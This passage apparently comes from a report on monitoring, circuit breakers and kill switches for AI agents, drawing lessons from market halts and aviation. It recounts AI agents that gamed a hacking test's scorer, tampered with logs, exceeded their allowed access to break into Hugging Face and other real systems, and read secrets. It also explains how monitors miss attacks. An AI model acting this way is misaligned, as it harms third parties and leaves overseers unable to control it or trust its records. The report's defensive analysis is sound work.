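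The mix of tasks could explain the monitor's scores. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the other 157 runs did. The test set had about the same mix, so a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run and no others would have matched the monitor, catching about 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flagging about four safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori did not compare the monitor with such a rule, so their test does not show that tracking the whole run improves detection. Tracking could still improve the timing, because an operator who stopped every communication task at the first step would get none of those tasks done.

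The definition of a violation also favours the monitor. A run counts as a violation if the agent accesses sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network, whatever it sends, even an email from which it has removed the personal details. The monitor uses the same rules, while a language model that correctly recognised such an email as harmless would be marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this definition may have inflated the number of violations.

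Violations were also far more common than in ordinary work. If one run in 100 ended in a violation and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 13 would be real.

The researchers do not say how long each step took. A warning of 3.7 steps gives a reviewer 18 seconds at the median pace in the TraceLab data, which is about five seconds per step. It gives about 105 seconds at the average pace of 28 seconds per step, which a few very long calls push up. In the earlier database example, a reviewer with no queue needed 75 seconds to understand an alert and stop the agent. For a typical agent, then, an alert alone would come too late, and the monitor would also have to pause the agent.

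Most tests of monitors report only whether the monitor catches a bad run. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for the timing of detection, compares two hypothetical detectors that are both 90% accurate. One flags a 20-step run at step 4, when harm can still be prevented, and the other flags it at the last step, when it is too late.

### Whether the agent waits

A blocking monitor makes the agent wait for a verdict before each action. A trailing monitor reads the log while the agent carries on, so some actions escape:

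actions that escape = (time to flag + time to stop) ÷ time per action.

If a trailing monitor takes 30 seconds to flag a problem and another 5 seconds to stop the agent, an agent that acts every 5 seconds completes seven more actions, so a warning 3.7 steps ahead would come too late. At the same pace, an agent could have taken up to 180 actions in the 15 minutes before the flag in OpenAI's DNS incident, and about 2,000 over the whole episode.

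Blocking doesn't have to slow an agent much. The language model that judged single steps in the SafetyDrift test took about 0.6 seconds per step. That would add less than 7 seconds to an average request with 11 tool calls, which takes 4.3 minutes.

A monitor that reads the whole run before every action has more to read each time. In a request with 113 tool calls, it would have to read 6,441 actions in total instead of 113. SafetyDrift avoids this by keeping only three values, but it discards nearly all the detail. Partnership on AI warns in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

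A sensible compromise is to make the agent wait only before actions that nobody can undo, and let a slower monitor follow the rest. Partnership on AI's examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. This list is short enough to be practical, though an agent that mostly sends emails would spend much of its time waiting.

### Setting a limit on deletions

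A circuit breaker only has to count, not predict. Besides deletions and spending, it can count messages or new sub-agents (agents that another agent starts).

Take the database from earlier, where an agent deletes 200 rows a second and the owner could reconstruct 5,000. Suppose the limit is 1,000 rows in any ten minutes. The earlier example assumed that the breaker counts and stops instantly, but a real one might read the log every 10 seconds and need 5 more to cut off the agent's access. In the worst case, the agent has deleted exactly 1,000 rows at one reading, which does not trip the breaker. It deletes 2,000 more before the next reading and another 1,000 while losing access:

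largest loss = limit + rate × (time between readings + time to stop)

= 1,000 + 200 × (10 + 5) = 4,000 rows.

Most of that loss comes from the delay. Halving the limit would save 500 rows, while reading the log every second would save 1,800.

The calculation assumes that the agent deletes rows gradually. A single command could delete 50,000 rows before the log shows any of them, so the database also needs to refuse any command that would delete more than a set number of rows. A slow agent could avoid the limit by deleting 1,000 rows every ten minutes, or 144,000 a day. A second limit of 2,000 rows in any 24 hours would keep the worst case for the day to 5,000, the most the owner can accept.

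Agents that each stay within their own limit can still cause a large loss together. Ten agents with separate breakers could delete 40,000 rows between them, so they need a shared limit as well. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up. At an average of about 58 messages each, a limit of 100 per agent might have stopped only the agents that posted most. A limit of 1,000 for the whole group would have tripped very early, provided the breaker counted messages on the unauthorised board.

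Sub-agents multiply in the same way. If each agent may start three others, a single agent can lead to 364 agents after five rounds without any of them breaking its own limit. A cap on the total number running at once prevents this.

The operator also has to decide what ends the pause. If the breaker resets itself after ten minutes and the agent still has the same task, it could delete up to 4,000 rows again. Claude Code's auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action, which is quick but does not require anyone to find out what went wrong. A stricter rule would keep the agent paused until someone has identified the cause and decided whether the agent or the limit was at fault. Existing law offers little guidance on restarting. Perez examined 40 laws and other AI governance documents and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven, and none fully explained when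 it may start again.

### Five seconds in May 2010

Financial exchanges have had automatic halts since the 1980s, and regulators have investigated in detail what happened when they tripped or failed to trip. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and rebounded in about 36 minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by the staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about \$4.1 billion. Its software aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

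The contracts fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, according to IFM (2011), but the exchange did not execute any. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and they rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

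The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) credited the pause with giving buyers time to enter orders. This is plausible, but nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. The recovery was incomplete. FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed well below its earlier level. Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures began to recover. In the 20 minutes around the pause, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

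Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is going on, but it was long enough here because other traders' software could respond. The committee doubted that this would always be true, since many firms' programs had shut down that day until senior staff could review them. It recommended considering a second, longer pause. When an AI agent makes a mistake, there are usually no other programs ready to correct it, so a five-second pause would mostly just delay the damage.

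The selling software had its own speed limit, but the limit was a share of total volume, so the software could sell faster as trading became more frantic. One lesson in the regulators' report, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that high volume does not reliably mean there are enough willing buyers and sellers. A limit that let an agent make 1% of all deletions on a busy system would have the same weakness.

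### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders that look like mistakes or would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had proposed this market-access rule in January, so the crash was not the original reason for it.

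The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than \$460 million through a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the error. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old version included a counter that stopped the software from sending more once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that version in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the software without testing the old code again.

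In July 2012, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, a reused setting activated old code on that server, which kept buying and selling long after the customers' orders were complete. It made four million trades from 212 orders in 45 minutes. A counter that should have stopped the code, in effect a circuit breaker, had not worked for seven years, and no one had noticed.

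Knight also had a \$2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight built up positions of about \$6.65 billion, at an average of \$2.5 million a second, so an automatic block could have tripped in about a second.

Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not sound alerts or show the limits, and that fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff still noticed the growing positions when the market opened. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the orders continued. One attempted repair made things worse because removing the new software from the seven working servers activated the old code there too. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

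The SEC concluded that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They could have disconnected it within minutes, because doing so does not require knowing what is wrong. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of another group's trading strategies, but not for the software that sent the orders.

A limit doesn't help if it is too high to trip. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that it still finds firms with unreasonable limits, and others that raise a limit temporarily without making sure it goes back down.

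### When the halts added to the trouble

After the flash crash, US exchanges also introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and funds. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, explain how these worked. Each share had a permitted price range around its average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies and heavily traded funds, the range was 5% either way, or 10% in the first 15 minutes of the trading day. If the best available price stayed at the edge of the range for more than 15 seconds, trading stopped for at least five minutes.

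On 24 August 2015, prices dropped sharply as the market opened. Trading paused in 302 of the 1,569 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, counts more than 1,300 halts across the market, some within a minute of trading starting or restarting.

Trading firms normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With so many shares and funds halted, firms struggled to value an ETF or offset the risk of buying it. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) found that the halts protected some investors from extreme prices, but that so many in quick succession made it harder for prices to recover. Some firms wanted to buy but could not, partly because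 of their own automatic risk limits, which the market-access rule required.

Wilson and colleagues were writing for the New York Stock Exchange, which had an interest in spreading the blame. The SEC's staff partly blamed the rules of NYSE Arca, one of the exchange's own markets, according to FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

The halts also clustered because they had a common cause. Gerig and Murphy found that the ETFs that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than those that moved with it least. The same could happen to agents that share a database. If the database slowed down and hundreds of agents began repeating their requests, they could all reach their limits within seconds, and someone would have to sort out hundreds of paused runs.

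Meanwhile, a larger circuit breaker, meant to pause the whole market after a 7% fall in the S&P 500, did not trip. The main fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, but the index itself showed a fall of only 5.2%. An SEC staff note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* explains that many shares had not yet opened on their main exchange, so the index was still using their closing prices from the previous Friday. A breaker that measures an agent's spending from yesterday's bill would likewise miss what the agent has spent today.

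Several of the later fixes dealt with how trading restarts after a pause. Under an amendment the SEC approved in 2017 (Federal Register, 2017), a pause lasts until the share's main exchange reopens trading, even if that takes more than ten minutes, and nobody may resume trading without a permitted price range in place. An operator could likewise require a paused agent to stay paused until its limits are active again.

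### Why prices and volumes make good triggers

An exchange records the price and size of every trade itself, so it does not rely on the trader's software to report them accurately. It can compare them with years of normal trading, and a computer can check them against a limit without judging what anyone intended. Pausing also leaves the market in a fairly safe state, since traders can cancel orders that the exchange has not executed. Monitoring deletions and spending has most of the same advantages if the database or the bank counts them instead of the agent.

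However, a sudden fall in price can come from real news or a typing error, and the price alone does not show which. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee noted that single mistaken trades had set off five-minute pauses. Similarly, 1,000 temporary files and the only copies of 1,000 contracts produce the same count. An operator could give more weight to files that have no backup, but somebody would have to know which files those are. Counting helps even less when one action does all the harm. The customer-feedback agent sent a single email, which no practical limit on messages would have stopped.

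## Kill switches and the problem of stopping cleanly

After a monitor raises an alarm or a circuit breaker trips, a kill switch still has to stop the agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a powerful AI system can run across many computers, so there may be no single plug to pull. An agent's work also spreads into payment systems, job queues and other agents, which can carry on after the model has stopped.

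Suppose a company asks an agent to refund customers it charged twice, and the agent starts refunding everyone (the numbers are invented). It has started three sub-agents, one for each sales region. Together they have put 600 refunds of \$40 into a queue, from which the payment system sends one every second. Stopping all of this takes five steps:

| Step | What continues if the operator does nothing else |
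|---|---|
| End the main agent's model output | The payment system sends the queued refunds, the sub-agents add more, and any script the agent has already started runs to its end |
| Revoke the main agent's credentials | The payment system sends the refunds it has already accepted, and sub-agents with their own credentials keep working |
| Cancel the queued refunds | The agents fill the queue again |
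| Stop the sub-agents and any other copies | The main agent keeps working and can start new ones |
| Save the records | Everything |

If the operator only ends the main agent's output, the queue alone pays out \$24,000 over the next ten minutes.

Revoking credentials can be slow. Many services accept a login token until it expires, without checking with the issuer, so an agent with a one-hour token might keep its access for most of that hour. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, session or agent, or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no test of that claim.

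The operator should stop the main agent before its sub-agents, because the main agent might replace any that disappear. The operator needs a list of which agent started which to find them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an organisation can reach every agent it governs itself, but loses that reach when its agents work with those of other organisations. If a sub-agent had passed some refunds to a bank's agent, the company would have to ask the bank to stop those refunds.

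The operator has to save the records before wiping or rebuilding any machine the agent used, because without them nobody can tell which customers have had a refund.

### When stopping does damage

A halt can leave a task half done. Suppose the payment system has sent 250 refunds when the operator shuts everything down, but the company's accounts show only 240. Anyone who finishes the job from those accounts will pay ten customers twice. Payment systems can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and refusing any second payment with the same number.

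Stopping an agent is riskier when it is moving data. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, copying each record and then deleting the original. If someone stops it after 4,000, neither database is complete, and a website that reads from the new one will be missing 6,000 customers. The agent could instead copy everything, wait for someone to check the copy, and only then delete the originals. Stopping it before the deletions would then leave the original database complete.

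Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone may stop by pressing a button, with a process plant, which must be shut down in sequence. A stationary escalator is usually safe, although a sudden stop can injure riders. In a chemical plant running a reaction that gives off heat, operators cut off the incoming chemicals first and keep the cooling running until the reaction dies down. Cutting all power at once could stop the cooling pumps while the chemicals kept reacting.

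An agent that is moving a database needs a procedure closer to the plant's. The operator can block new work immediately, allow a short time to finish or undo the current step, and then stop whatever is still running. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on clusters of computers, does something similar. By default, it signals a program to exit and kills it if it is still running 30 seconds later.

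The agent should not do its own clean-up, because it may be the part that has gone wrong. A simple, separately tested program is safer, like the fixed recovery manoeuvre in Auto GCAS. That program needs its own credentials, or revoking the agent's access would block the clean-up.

An operator should wait for the agent to finish its current step only if finishing does less harm than leaving the step half done. If the agent is sending passwords to a stranger, the operator should cut the connection immediately and repair any unfinished work later.

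### Thirty-five seconds after the order

OpenAI has built a central system to stop model output across its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the same figure. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, lists an alert that did not lead to the expected stop as one of OpenAI's reasons for changing its procedures.

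The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how the halt works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model that is being trained or tested. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
2. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
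3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay occurs because the permission check can reuse a recent cached answer, so a job may keep running until that answer expires. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

Even if someone gave the order to stop at the first deletion, the agent in the earlier database example would delete 7,000 rows in 35 seconds, more than its owner could reconstruct. Refusing further output also does not stop a script that is already running, so Control Room covers only the first row of the table above.

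If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Auto GCAS instead stays off when a subsystem fails, because an unnecessary pull-up can endanger an aircraft. Refusing is a reasonable default for research jobs, which can usually wait, but Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, so one fault could interrupt many healthy jobs at once. OpenAI's customer services have separate shutdown arrangements.

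The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to notice a problem and order a halt. In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. Once paged, its safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false; otherwise, they should pause the activity. If each stage took the full half hour, the 35-second halt would be about 1% of the total. In the DNS incident, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it. Control Room could have shortened only the part of that delay after a decision to stop.

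Automatic triggers can stop a system without waiting for a person to decide. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations when the staff it pages do not respond.

None of this helps if monitoring misses the problem. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, 20 of the 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time.

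### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that set up their own message board in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack. Some of them also reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
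| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff trace the activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | A shared software service has failed under the agents' activity, and staff discover that someone has taken administrator control of it. They take it offline, save its storage and revoke the agents' credentials. |
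| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet six minutes after midnight. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
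| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents probably attacked Hugging Face. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved version of the model. |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Staff investigated and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route through the network, but let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This would be an improvement, but it would not have helped if the team had again let the test run. The 30-minute rule deals with that problem more directly. Staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not easily have dismissed the alarm as false, but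 someone could still argue that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test.

On 5 July, OpenAI took several of the right steps to stop the agents and saved the service's storage. It handled the restart less well. Staff had fixed the flaws they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed.

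Responders stopped the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the 19 July alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. They read the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a response within the new one-hour timetable could have prevented that. But the alert concerned unusual account activity, and staff only later connected it to ExploitGym. A system like Control Room can stop the right job only after it has been identified, which can take much longer than 35 seconds.

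Stopping the tests also left a lot to clean up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The account from the previous afternoon remained until 00:55, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the tests.

Leftovers like these can help other agents. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents' output would not have prevented that.

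### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, according to Perez. It could defend its own systems but could not halt the agents or warn their operator. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the attack involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of one every 12 seconds. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

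OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account the agents had used. It contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an attack on its own systems. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had deleted the files while cleaning up, the two companies might have taken longer to recognise that they were investigating the same incident.

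An agent can also try to falsify records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work inside OpenAI for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation*, reporting that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, and that agents tried to tamper with logs while attempting to trick the test's scoring program. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified.

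OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Both accounts could be right if the agents altered their own transcripts but could not change a separate log. An operator should therefore keep a copy of the records somewhere the agent cannot write to.

The outside investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so the account of how OpenAI stopped the agents comes from the company's own report. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI hired, helped validate the key findings.

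### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Hugging Face at least stopped the part of the attack it could see. Perez examined about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, analyzed 1,213 of them, and found that nobody had stepped in to stop the system in roughly 80% of those. For the incidents that could have been stopped but weren't, Perez asked whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing. The gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents.

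Perez had two language models from different companies, rather than people, classify the incidents independently under rules he had fixed in advance. Fixing the rules made it harder to adjust the categories to suit the results, and using two models should have exposed some of the mistakes peculiar to each. But the models could agree and still be wrong, because they may have learned similar assumptions from similar training data. If an incident report failed to mention a stop, both could also record that none took place. Deciding whether someone could have stopped a system also means judging what might have happened, often from a short description.

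The 80% figure probably overstates how often AI systems go unstopped, because an agent stopped before it does damage may never appear in an incident collection. The sample also includes many kinds of AI system, so the figure doesn't measure how often kill switches on agents fail. The finding about technical capacity is more useful here, and it fits the case of the OpenClaw agent that kept deleting emails after repeated commands to stop.

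People sometimes have the authority and the means to stop something but do not. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June had a harder decision, because they had to work out whether the agents' behaviour was dangerous or just part of a hacking test.

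### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system using "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Many agents may fall outside the requirement. A system usually counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product's safety equipment or because people use it in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, even if it deleted a company's database.

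The Act also leaves "safe state" open to interpretation. For the refund agent, it could mean only that no more money goes out. A stricter reading would require the company to have cancelled each refund or else sent and recorded it. Perez adds that stop requirements rarely specify who may stop a system, when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

Perez reports that members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The date is uncertain, because an August article on Rep. Lieu's website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), describes lawmakers as still stepping up efforts to introduce such a bill. Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI when Perez's article appeared in October. A June executive order on frontier AI does not specify who may order a company to halt a model it has released.

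On 12 June, the government nevertheless used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, with the last on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the method.

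The export-control order therefore had clear authority, but its evidence was disputed and it affected far more people than the government had named. The restart was more orderly because Anthropic had fixed an identified problem and restored access gradually. No general law required the fix or the gradual return. Perez proposes a legal duty to keep a working way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and emergency powers over the computing infrastructure that agents use. Perez also proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence.

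Companies can settle some of these questions themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would specify who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return. It now considers each type of work separately before restarting it, and sets conditions on network access, monitoring and review. It did not let even its lower-risk hacking tests resume automatically.

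## Where the aviation comparison fails

Auto GCAS can act without the pilot's approval because it largely meets five conditions: a measurable hazard, a known boundary, a reliable backup action, independent sensing and few enough false alarms. AI agents meet some of these conditions better than a fighter aircraft does and fall far short on others, depending on the kind of harm.

### The same upload can be routine or a leak

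Developers keep code in a repository, a store of a project's files and their history. An agent often finishes a task by uploading its changes there with a command called a push. The push is routine if the repository is private and belongs to the developer's team, but it could publish the company's source code if the repository is public. The command and the files can be identical in both cases, so a tripwire that checks only those can't distinguish a routine push from a leak.

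Anthropic now has Claude Code's classifier check whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. This replaces part of a hard question about permission with a fact that software can look up. But open-source code belongs in a public repository, and a private repository could belong to a competitor, so the check can't fully settle whether a push is allowed. That depends on the owner's permission, which may be recorded only in an old email or not at all.

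Permission matters in other tasks too. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full control of the account. That role is right for some jobs, and was excessive here only because the person had asked for read-only access. Auto mode caught the mismatch, which shows that its classifier can sometimes compare an action with a request, though Anthropic selected this example from its successes.

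Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a harder case. In four incidents during hacking tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Someone reading only the commands could not have known whether they were part of the simulated exercise or an intrusion into a real system.

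Still, some harms are easy to measure. Software can count the records an agent deletes, the payments it makes, and the outside computers it contacts. In one of the four incidents, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application, according to Fortune (2026). A circuit breaker with a limit of 100 outside addresses would have tripped after about 1% of them. For a test that is supposed to have no internet access, the limit could be zero.

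The harms that are easiest to count are not always the worst. Anthropic graded harm in real coding sessions from 0 to 10, giving deleting rows from a production database as an example of a 7 and leaking a company's entire source code as an example of a 10. The owner may be able to restore deleted rows from a backup, but code can leak in a single upload, and the owner cannot make strangers delete their copies.

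### Nobody can list every failure in advance

Auto GCAS has a map of the ground, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody could write an equivalent list of an agent's possible failures, because developers design agents to work out their own steps in many different settings. An agent with 20 tools that makes 11 tool calls, the average for a request in the TraceLab data, could use its tools in 20<sup>11</sup> different sequences, or about 200 trillion, even before counting the possible inputs to each call.

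Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar problem in the EU's AI Act. The Act implicitly assumes that a system has clear limits when a company deploys it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. An agent that plans its own steps and picks up new tools fits neither assumption well.

But Auto GCAS doesn't have a list of failures either. A pilot may be flying towards a mountain because they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted, and the system responds the same way each time. Its designers had to specify where the aircraft must not go, which is much easier than listing the reasons it might go there.

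Operators can do something similar by limiting an agent's access. If only two of the 20 tools can send data outside the company, removing those two prevents every sequence of tool calls that would leak data directly, including those nobody has thought of. This works only if none of the other 18 can send data out. A tool that runs arbitrary commands, for example, probably could.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest tests after agents with internet access acted against real people during hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming. Anthropic has also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems, according to Fortune (2026).

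These limits make some work harder, such as testing what an agent could do in a real attack. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so a closed test may be a poorer guide. A limit can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did in Anthropic's tests. To catch this, an operator could have a small program try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each run, and cancel the run if the program connects.

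Limiting access doesn't prevent harm that an agent does through access it needs. An agent that answers customers has to be able to write to them, and it can use that ability to tell them something false.

### Most agents can wait, but an aircraft cannot

When Auto GCAS activates, rolling level and pulling up is almost always the right response. No single response works as well for agents. For example, stopping an agent halfway through a database migration can leave records missing.

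Most agents can stop where they are, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do in flight. A coding agent that pauses between two tool calls can usually continue from its record the next morning, so the safe state is easier to reach for this kind of work than for an F-16.

AI companies already use pauses in this way. OpenAI describes a monitor that checks an agent's whole run for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. Fortune reports that a similar tool at Anthropic blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person.

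A false alarm can waste far less time if the monitor pauses the agent instead of ending its task. In a hypothetical case, a monitor wrongly stops an agent three hours into a job, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to clear the alarm. Pausing the agent wastes ten minutes, while ending the task wastes three hours and ten minutes if the agent has saved nothing. The operator could tolerate 19 times as many false pauses for the same amount of lost time, and could therefore make the monitor much more sensitive.

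A pause can do harm when events continue without the agent. If an agent is selling one group of shares and buying another to keep a client's risk steady, a pause between the two leaves the client exposed to price changes until someone responds. Pausing an agent that is defending a network from attack could help the attacker. These jobs need a backup action planned in advance, as flying does. When an agent is writing code or sorting files, waiting is usually good enough.

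### When the monitor has the agent's blind spots

MCAS relied on one sensor, so a single fault could trigger it wrongly. A monitor can have a similar weakness if it is a copy of the model it watches, or a closely related model. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how one of OpenAI's own models reviews tens of millions of interactions by the company's internal coding agents. If both models learned in training that a certain shortcut is acceptable, the agent may take it and the monitor may approve it.

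Even a modest overlap could matter. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Now suppose that a quarter of the agent's harmful actions come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, and that it misses all of these. Its overall miss rate becomes

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.325,

or more than three times as high. These numbers are invented, and the real overlap could be much smaller. An operator could estimate it by testing the monitor on equally difficult failures by agents from two companies. If the monitor misses many more failures by its own company's agents, the two probably share blind spots.

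A monitor from another company would probably reduce the overlap, although models trained on much of the same text may still share some mistakes. That company's model would also need access to the agent's work, which could include confidential code.

It is better to use some safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement. A database's count of deleted rows is correct whether or not a model thinks the deletions are reasonable. Withholding the agent's explanations from the monitor, as Claude Code does with its classifier, can also help.

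Anthropic's search for past intrusions shows the value of a second method. In July, the company used an AI agent to find transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The agent found about 141,000 but missed another set, which contained the fourth intrusion. That set turned up in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR. Nothing suggests that the search agent shared a blind spot with the agents it was investigating, and it may just have looked in the wrong place. But a second search of the same kind might have missed the same records.

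Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Only the first stage was independent of Claude's judgement about what counts as misconduct.

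### A failure rate that changes with each model

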